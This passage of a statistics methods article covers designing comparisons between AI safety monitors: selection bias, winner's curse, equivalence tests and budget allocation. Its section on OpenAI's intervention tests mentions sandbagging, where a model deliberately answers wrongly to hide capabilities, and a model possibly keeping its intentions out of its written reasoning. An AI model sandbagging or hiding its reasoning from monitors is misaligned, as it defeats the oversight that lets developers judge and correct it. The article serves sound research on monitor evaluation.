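For D = 1, this ratio is 0.424/0.170, or about 2.5. If the true lead is 1.5 points, the average lead among studies with significant results would be about 3.8 points.

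| True difference, in standard errors | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign among significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 | 9% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 | below 0.01% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 | below 0.001% |

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that the exaggeration always falls as power rises. They also prove that when power is below 50%, the confidence intervals of significant results contain the true value less often than they should. For D = 1, only 84% of these 95% intervals do.

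In the example, A's observed lead was 4 points. If its true lead were 2 points, the study would have about 25% power and the significant estimates would average 3.9 points, so an estimate of 4 points is typical of the significant results a 2-point lead would produce. A team that assumed the true lead was 4 points would plan a follow-up with about 590 transcripts, which would have only 29% power to detect a 2-point lead.

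A significant result is more likely to favour the wrong monitor when a study has only a few training runs. If the better monitor's true lead is one standard error, a t test on three runs has a power of about 10%, and 4% of its significant results favour the wrong monitor.

Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the first-born children of the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to be girls than those of other parents. The standard error was 3.3 points, and the literature on birth ratios suggests true differences well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant result from this survey would have a 19% chance of having the wrong sign and would overstate the size of the difference eightfold on average.

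The ratio depends on an assumed true difference, and critics think this makes it too easy to dismiss a result, because a sceptic can always assume a tiny difference. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* instead recommends the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed difference that would be significant. In the transcript example it is 3 points, whatever the true lead. Gelman's reply, published with Lakens's blog post *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025), defends the calculation as a way to understand how selecting on significance affects estimates. He says that a design analysis should generally come before any study. The critical effect size is easier to defend in a paper, but readers still need some idea of plausible differences to interpret it. If true gaps between good monitors are usually about 1 point, a study that needs 3 points for significance will exaggerate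 almost every gap it reports.

### OpenAI's correction to its intervention tests

Selecting which problems to count can distort a score before anyone runs a significance test. In OpenAI's intervention tests, the model answers each problem 30 times with an added element, such as a hint, and 30 times without it. The estimated effect is the rise in the share of answers that match the hint. The original study dropped every problem with an estimated effect of zero or less, because a hint that has no effect causes no behaviour for a monitor to detect.

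However, when a hint does nothing, its estimated effect is still positive on almost half of the problems by chance. Guan and colleagues described this error in April 2026, using a simulated test in which the hint has no effect on 90% of problems and a large effect on 10%. In such a test, the hint has no effect on roughly four out of five problems that pass the original rule.

These problems make the monitor look worse than it is. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 20% of the time with or without the hint, but in a small sample picks it in 5 of 30 answers without the hint and 8 of 30 with it. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points, which implies that the hint caused 37.5% (0.10/0.267) of the answers that match it. The hint actually caused none of them, so a monitor that flags none is correct, but its measured true positive rate is zero.

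A stricter filter keeps a problem only if its estimated effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors. This removes most of the noise but exaggerates the effects that survive, for the same reason that significant differences are exaggerated. Guan and colleagues call such problems "p-hacked" survivors. Suppose a hint truly raises the share of matching answers from 20% to 30%, and the standard error is 11 points. The problem passes only if the estimate is above about 21 points, which happens about one time in seven, and the estimate then averages about 27 points. The hint actually caused a third of the matching answers, but the inflated estimate implies about 70%. A monitor that flags exactly a third of those answers should have a true positive rate of 1 but instead gets about one half.

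The error doesn't cancel when two monitors judge the same answers. If monitor A flags 70% of the matching answers and monitor B flags 40%, both exceed the true requirement of one third and should score 1. With the inflated requirement of 70%, A still scores 1 but B scores only 0.57.

OpenAI's new procedure uses different responses for choosing the problems and for scoring them:

1. In each condition, randomly assign 60% of the responses (18 of 30) to selection and the other 12 to estimation.
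2. Keep the problem if its effect in the selection part exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
3. Calculate g-mean² from the estimation part alone, and drop the problem if its effect there is zero or negative.
4. Average the scores of the remaining problems.

A lucky fluctuation among the first 18 responses doesn't affect the other 12, so the filter in step 2 no longer inflates the estimate. Step 3 still inflates it somewhat, because it keeps only positive effects. In the example with a true effect of 10 points, the estimates that pass step 3 average about 20 points. For a true effect of 40 points, the inflation is only about 1 point. The split also makes the filter less sensitive. A hint that raises the share of matching answers from 20% to 60% would pass about 93% of the time with 30 responses per condition, but only about 77% of the time with 18.

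The correction changed how OpenAI interpreted a reinforcement learning run of a frontier model. Late in the run, monitorability had appeared to fall on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers incorrectly to hide its capabilities. Such a fall would occur if the model had learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, but the average effect on the retained problems had also fallen towards zero. The researchers read samples from before and after the drop. Many of the later wrong answers came from problems with low effects and often didn't match the hinted wrong answer, so the model was apparently just making mistakes.

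OpenAI reports an intervention score only if at least 10% of the problems are valid. The original rule made this threshold almost useless because it counted nearly half of the problems as valid even when the hint had no effect. With the new filter, the valid share drops below 10% from about step 600, so there are too few valid problems to report a score for the period when monitorability appeared to fall. The test therefore can't show whether the model's reasoning remained easy to monitor during that period. OpenAI also used the new filter when it added monitorability results to the system cards of o3 and three GPT-5 models.

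Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same split of 18 and 12 responses and the same 10% threshold. A monitor detected Beam's sandbagging with high accuracy, but the comparison model, GLM-5.3-Flash, has no score on that test because the prompts made it sandbag too rarely. On a test of deference to authority, Beam scored about 0.90 and GLM-5.3-Flash between 0.5 and 0.6. Each model is scored only on problems where the intervention changed its behaviour, so two models may be scored on different problems, which would make the comparison less precise than a fully paired one.

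Filtering on a positive effect remains common in research on monitorability. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which appeared six months after the correction, averages over questions with a positive total effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* also skips problems without a positive effect, and estimates the effect from four responses per condition. If a model follows a hint 20% of the time by chance, about 32% of problems without any true effect will pass. Each will appear to have an effect of at least 25 points, the smallest positive difference measurable with four responses per condition.

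### The best seed, layer or threshold

A developer who trains probes on many layers with many seeds and reports the best one is also selecting partly for luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that separates the luck from the real advantage. Suppose the true accuracies of K candidates have a standard deviation of s, and each measured accuracy has its own random error with a standard deviation of e. The best measured candidate is then on average

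κ × √(s² + e²)

above the average of all candidates, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16). Only a share s²/(s² + e²) of this lead is real.

For example, suppose 16 probes have true accuracies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each is measured with a standard error of 2 points. The top-scoring probe will appear to be about 4 points above average, but only 0.8 points of that lead will be real. With 16 times as many test items, the standard error shrinks to half a point. The top-scoring probe will then appear to be about 2 points above average, and 1.6 points of that lead will be real.

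Hu and Tang measured the effect in an experiment that resembles tuning a monitor's prompt. Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of items. With 16 items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Gains measured on 16 validation items were also too high for the automatic prompt optimisers GEPA and MIPROv2, by up to 26 and 7 points respectively.

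Selecting on one set of items and reporting results on another corrects this bias. In Hu and Tang's experiment, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Holding items out doesn't reduce noise, so the held-out set must still be large enough for the planned comparison. The set also stops being held-out if the team looks at the result and then chooses another probe.

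In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) did this with test questions. After a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan focused on the two that shifted most, wrote new questions for them, and reported only the results from those questions. A lead that stands out among many subgroups also needs to be tested on new items, because it is probably exaggerated even if it survives a correction for multiple tests.

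Selecting a good seed is legitimate when the seeds really differ, and the best of 100 seeds gave a small gain in the Gemini probe study. But the comparison has to treat both monitors alike. If A is the best of 100 seeds and B is a single run, a held-out test can show that the finished monitor A beats the finished monitor B, but not that A's method is better, because B's developer might have found an equally good seed by trying 100.

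Choosing a monitor's threshold on the same items used to measure its accuracy also inflates the result. Suppose the monitor's scores are pure noise and the developer picks the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy on 50 positives and 50 negatives. The balanced accuracy on those items will average about 56%, although any threshold would average 50% on new ones.

When no unused items are left, a bootstrap can estimate the inflation in the winner's score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) developed one for leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*. It repeatedly draws a sample smaller than the full test set, finds the winner in that sample and measures how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all items. Scaling the average excess to the size of the full test set gives the correction. For SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the correction lowers the leading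 score from 79.2% to 78.3%. To check the method, they chose the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. A team could apply the method to a set of probes, but it would have to include every probe it tried, not only those that did well enough to report.

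### "No significant difference"

A non-significant result can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose a team wants to replace a text monitor, A, with a probe, B, that costs less to run, and tests both on 400 sabotage transcripts. Only A is right on 26 of them and only B is right on 18. McNemar's test gives z = 8/√44 = 1.21 (p = 0.23). The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −1.2 to 5.2 percentage points, so B could be missing five more cases of sabotage in every hundred than A, yet the team might report that the monitors perform equally well.

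To show that monitors A and B are practically equal, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run an equivalence test, which consists of two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that A leads by at least the margin and the other against the hypothesis that B does. If both are significant at the 5% level, the monitors count as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero.

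With a margin of 3 points, the monitors in the example fail this test too. The observed lead is 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.66, so the 90% interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7. The study is inconclusive because it establishes neither a difference nor equivalence. Even if the monitors were exactly equal and disagreed on 11% of transcripts, a study of 400 transcripts would have only about a 13% chance of establishing equivalence. Reaching 80% power would take about 1,050 transcripts, or about 1,700 if B were truly 1 point worse.

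A non-inferiority test uses only one of the two one-sided tests. It suits this team better because nobody would object if the cheap probe were more accurate. B is non-inferior if the data rule out that it is 3 or more points worse than A, but the interval extends to 4.7 points, so they don't. The data do show that A is non-inferior to B, but that doesn't help a team that wants to save money. If the monitors are equally accurate, the non-inferiority test needs about 760 transcripts for 80% power.

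The team has to set the equivalence margin before seeing the data, based on the consequences of missed sabotage and false alarms. Otherwise, someone could see an interval that ends at 4.7 points, choose a margin of 5, and declare the monitors equivalent.

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) tested whether turning off a small model's reasoning was "not meaningfully worse" than a more elaborate setup, using a margin they had registered in advance. The elaborate setup repeated a call without reasoning when the first attempt had nearly run out of tokens. Turning reasoning off passed in 7 of 9 comparisons. In a later study with other setups, they reported one comparison as inconclusive instead of counting it as a tie.

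Kaplan also sets equivalence bounds in advance and, when a test finds no change, reports how large a change the test could have missed. As another check, Kaplan compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model, where the true difference is zero. A monitoring team could check its own pipeline by comparing two sets of verdicts from the same prompted monitor.

Showing that two monitors are equivalent on one trained model doesn't show that they are equivalent across models trained with the same recipe. With three training runs of the monitored model, the 90% interval for the average difference between monitors extends 1.7 times the standard deviation of that difference across runs to either side of the average. Even if the observed average difference were zero, showing equivalence within a margin of 3 points would require that standard deviation to be below about 1.8 points.

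## How should a fixed budget be divided?

A team with another $200 to spend might be able to train the monitored model once more or buy 10,000 more items. Which purchase reduces the error more depends on the prices, the variance components and the claim the team wants to make.

### Items per training run

Suppose the team trains the monitored model several times with one recipe, and both monitors judge n items from each run. Every run has a fixed training cost plus a cost for each item. For a given budget, the variance of A's average advantage is lowest when

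n* = √((cost per run / cost per item) × (residual variance / seed variance))

This example uses illustrative prices of $200 per run and $0.02 per item, and the invented variance components from the earlier study, 0.10 for the residual and 0.0009 for the seed. The optimal number of items per run, n*, is then √(10,000 × 111), or about 1,050. Each run costs $221 including its items, so $2,000 pays for nine runs.

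In *Sampling*, Snijders (2001) credits this rule to Cochran's 1977 textbook and points out that n* doesn't depend on the total budget. A team with more money should therefore train more runs and keep the number of items per run the same. The same n* also minimizes the cost of reaching a chosen precision.

The exact number of items per run matters little. Ignoring rounding to whole runs, using 500 or 2,000 items per run would widen the interval by only 2% to 3% at the same budget, while using 100 would widen it by about a third. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a similarly small penalty for missing the optimal number of times to run a language model on each coding problem. By their estimate, five runs per problem are optimal if a new problem costs as much as 88 model responses. If problems actually cost ten times as much, staying with five runs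 would widen the interval by 1.3%, and if they cost a tenth as much, by 9%.

The rule assumes constant prices, equal numbers of items in every run, and independent seed effects and residuals. It also leaves out item effects, so it suits claims about only the tested items, or studies that use new items for every run. If all runs share the same items and the claim extends to new ones, a larger item set is better. In that case, about eight runs on 2,500 items give the lowest variance for $2,000. Their 95% half-width is 2.7 points, compared with 2.8 for nine runs on 1,100 items. That gain disappears if the extra 1,400 items also cost $1 each to write and label.

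The planner also has to guess the seed variance. If A's advantage varies between runs by 6 points instead of 3, n* falls by half, to about 530, but the number of runs needed to detect a given difference roughly quadruples. In *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, Candel and van Breukelen (2026) plan for the worst case. They set a plausible range for each unknown, find the values that make each design within budget least precise, and choose the design with the highest minimum precision. For the seed variance, the worst case is the top of the range. This method guarantees the planned power anywhere in the range, but they acknowledge that preparing for an unlikely extreme can make a study very expensive.

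### More models or more seeds

To support a claim about models in general, the team also has to choose between adding new models and repeating runs of the same ones. The table compares four designs using the illustrative components. Each has 4,500 transcripts, and the t multiplier uses the number of models minus one as its degrees of freedom.

| Models | Runs per model | Items | Total runs | Standard error | t multiplier | 95% half-width |
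|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 500 | 9 | 2.2 points | 4.30 | 9.4 points |
| 9 | 1 | 500 | 9 | 1.6 points | 2.31 | 3.8 points |
| 6 | 3 | 250 | 18 | 1.8 points | 2.57 | 4.6 points |
| 18 | 1 | 250 | 18 | 1.4 points | 2.11 | 3.0 points |

Using nine models instead of three cuts the half-width by 60% without adding runs or transcripts. The standard error falls by only a quarter, and the rest of the gain comes from the smaller multiplier. Six models with three runs each give a larger half-width than nine with one run each, although they cost almost twice as much at the illustrative prices ($3,690 versus $1,890).

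Research on AI agents supports the same preference. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of agent runs, variance is lowest when every run uses a new variant of the task. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) adds that repeats become worthwhile when each new unit uses some of the budget in addition to its runs, because repeats produce more data from each unit.

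Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured where the exception begins. Coding agents wrote several programs for the same machine-learning idea, and the researchers trained each program with three seeds. A second seed per program reduces the variance at a fixed budget only if

cost of a new program / cost of a seed > 2 × program variance / seed variance

One seed per program was the better choice unless writing a program cost roughly ten times as much as training it. The threshold was about 13 times the training cost in one setting and 9.5 times in the other.

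In the illustrative monitor study, results vary as much between models as between seeds, so the threshold is much lower. With 500 items, a second run per model reduces the variance when adding a model costs more than about 1.7 training runs beyond the model's own run. This extra cost could be the engineering work needed to support another architecture. The real threshold is somewhat higher, because fewer models also mean a larger t multiplier. If a team uses published open models, somebody else has already paid for the training, so one run per model is the natural design.

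With one run per model, however, the researcher can estimate only the sum of the model variance and the seed variance. If A does unusually well on one of the nine models, nobody can tell whether it suits that model or only that training run. The interval for the average is still valid because it depends only on the sum, but the researcher can't estimate the seed variance needed for n* or support a claim about any one recipe. A compromise with nine runs is to use seven models and train two of them twice. This increases the half-width from 3.8 to about 4.3 points and gives an estimate of the seed variance with only two degrees of freedom.

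For a claim about one recipe, more runs of that one model are better than more models, because runs of other models give no direct information about how the recipe varies. Nine runs of the model with 500 items give a half-width of 3.3 points, while three runs give 9.1 points. The design with nine different models gives no interval because it includes only one run of the recipe.

### Planning by simulation

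The formulas become awkward when the analysis resets a threshold, groups items by scenario or drops failed runs. Simulation can handle all of these, because the planner generates artificial studies and analyses them like real ones:

1. Run a pilot with at least two training runs for each of several models. One run per model can't separate the two variances.
2. Estimate the variance components, with an interval for each.
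3. Choose the smallest difference that would change the decision. The difference observed in the pilot is a poor choice because it is so noisy.
4. List the affordable designs and simulate many studies for each, with the chosen difference as the truth.
5. Analyse every simulated study exactly as planned for the real one, including the choice of threshold, exclusions and corrections for multiple tests.
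6. Count the share of studies that find a significant difference in the right direction, which is the power. Repeat with a true difference of zero to check that the false positive rate is close to 5%.
7. Revise the design until the power is sufficient, then freeze the design and the analysis before collecting data.

For a claim about models in general, the core of the program looks like this:

```
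for each design (M models, S runs per model, n items):
    successes = 0
    repeat 2,000 times:
        v  = draw variance components from the pilot's uncertainty
        d  = simulate scores with mean = smallest difference
        m  = average of d for each model
        se = sqrt(variance(m)/M + item_variance(d)/n)
        if mean(m) > t(0.975, M-1) * se: successes += 1
    power = successes / 2,000
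```

With 2,000 simulated repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The simulation can draw scores from a normal distribution when each score is an average over hundreds of items. For rare errors or small subgroups, it should generate individual right-or-wrong verdicts instead.

Drawing new variance components in each repetition matters because power can depend heavily on them. With nine models, one run each and 500 items, the power to detect a 5-point difference is about 76% if the standard deviations between models and between runs are both 3 points, but only about 32% if both are 6 points. Candel and van Breukelen object that averaging power over such possibilities doesn't guarantee the required power in the one trial that takes place, so the planner should also check power under the least favourable plausible values.

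Some designs can be ruled out without simulation. Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, show that a trial with too few clusters, such as schools in an education trial, can't reach the desired power, however many participants it has. Training runs have the same kind of minimum. For example, detecting a difference as large as the spread between runs takes at least ten runs.

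Messing tested how much planning from a pilot helps on MMLU with a fixed number of model calls. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from an allocation guided by a 30-question pilot. The guided allocation used its calls on new questions until the pool of 200 ran out, then on new prompt wordings. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, using fewer items and more judges reduced the projected standard error by 9% for the same budget.

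*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), a study of agents that search documents for answers, gives an example of such a plan. The researchers estimated the variances from an audit of 96 questions. Before making the new model calls, they fixed the question sets, the main comparison and a target of 34.35 million tokens. One design used the tokens for 446 questions, with two agent runs per question and each run scored once. Another used them for 174 questions, with two runs per question and each run scored five times.

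A sample size from another study's power analysis is useful only if both studies count the same thing. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play five games and found that using more than about 150 "seeds" per game would hardly have increased the share of detectable differences. Their seeds are repeated plays by models that were already trained, so the result doesn't apply to training runs.

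Freezing the plan takes little time. Ning and colleagues fixed the weights for choosing between programs 73 seconds before the final evaluation began. They disclose that they had already seen results on the final test data for 12 of the 18 tasks, which weakens the protection from freezing.

### Stopping early

A team could save money by stopping early if a difference is large. But checking for significance after each batch and stopping at the first significant result inflates the false positive rate, to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level. Confidence intervals have the same problem. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary interval has its stated coverage only if the sample size doesn't depend on the results.

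The simplest remedy is to plan a few checks and divide the 5% among them, for example 2.5% at each of two. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) is a less wasteful version for reinforcement learning. It trains each algorithm in batches of, for example, five runs and applies a permutation test after each batch, with limits that control the overall error rate. It stops when it finds a significant difference or reaches a maximum, such as 30 runs. In one example, the test distinguished two algorithms after five runs each on one task, but could not distinguish them after 30 on another. The paper describes the second result as equal performance, although it shows only that the test found no difference.

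When both monitors judge the same runs, the first check has to come later. If the first of two checks uses the 2.5% level, a sign-flip test needs at least seven pairs to reach significance. With seven pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.016.

Teams that want to check results at any time can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applied this to published results for 395 language models and found that the extra protection has little downside even with a single planned check. Halfway through MMLU, the method could establish half of the 190 pairwise rankings among the top twenty models. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) allows a check after each complete repetition of a benchmark, but its conclusions apply only to that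 benchmark's fixed set of items. A claim about a recipe for training monitors also needs a stopping rule for training runs, not only for items.

Another option is to stop when the interval is narrow enough, regardless of which monitor is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses Bayesian intervals for this and warns that the items must come in random order and the model must not change during the evaluation. For training runs, the rule also needs a minimum number of runs, because three runs that happen to give similar results can make the interval look narrow far too early.

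### Stored transcripts and published results

Training costs the most in these designs, but the team pays for it only once. In the study with nine runs and 4,500 transcripts, training accounts for $1,800 of the $1,890 total. If the team keeps the transcripts, it can later score a new monitor on the same items and runs for less than the remaining $90, and the comparison with the old monitors is fully paired.

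The stored record has to contain everything a future monitor might read, including the reasoning and tool outputs. A probe also needs activations. For 4,500 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, storing one layer with 4,096 two-byte values per token takes about 370 gigabytes. Keeping the model checkpoints and recomputing the activations may be cheaper.

As developers reuse stored transcripts, they learn which monitors do well on them, so the transcripts gradually become tuning data. A team can guard against this by leaving some runs untouched until the final comparison. For a claim about a training recipe, the team should hold out whole training runs, because new items from a run already used still share its seed effect.

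Published averages are of little use for planning later studies. A table with one row for each combination of item, training run and monitor, giving the score, verdict, label and scenario, lets others calculate the discordance rate, the correlation between items and the seed variance. It would also help fill the largest gap in the planning data, which is how much one monitor's advantage over another varies across retrainings of the monitored model. The transcripts can stay private if they contain dangerous material. Zhou and colleagues released the outcome of every run on every problem but not the programs that the models wrote.

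### Minimum designs

The table gives the smallest designs with about 80% power at a two-sided 5% level. Each design compares two finished monitors on the same transcripts, with one transcript per item and run, and uses the invented variance components. At the illustrative prices, the designs for a 3-point difference cost about $24 for one existing model, $3,120 for one recipe and $4,800 for models in general, excluding the cost of writing items.

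The numbers of runs and models are the least certain. If the standard deviations between runs and between models were 6 points instead of 3, the designs for detecting a 5-point difference would have about 42% power for the recipe and 33% for models in general. When comparing recall, the item counts include only positives. If several items share a scenario, the planner has to multiply these counts by the design effect.

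| Claim: A is more accurate than B... | To detect 5 points | To detect 3 points | Assumptions behind the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| on this trained model | 1 existing run, 440 items | 1 existing run, 1,220 items | Independent items; the monitors disagree on 14% of them; normal approximation |
| on models from this recipe | 7 runs, 1,000 shared items | 13 runs, 2,000 shared items | A's advantage has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs; item components total 0.04 and the residual is 0.10; t test with runs minus one degrees of freedom, plus an item term |
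| on models in general | 9 models with 1 run each, 1,000 shared items | 20 models with 1 run each, 2,000 shared items | Unrelated models; standard deviations of 3 points between models and 3 between runs; item and model-by-item components of 0.02 each and a residual of 0.10; t test with models minus one degrees of freedom, plus an item term |
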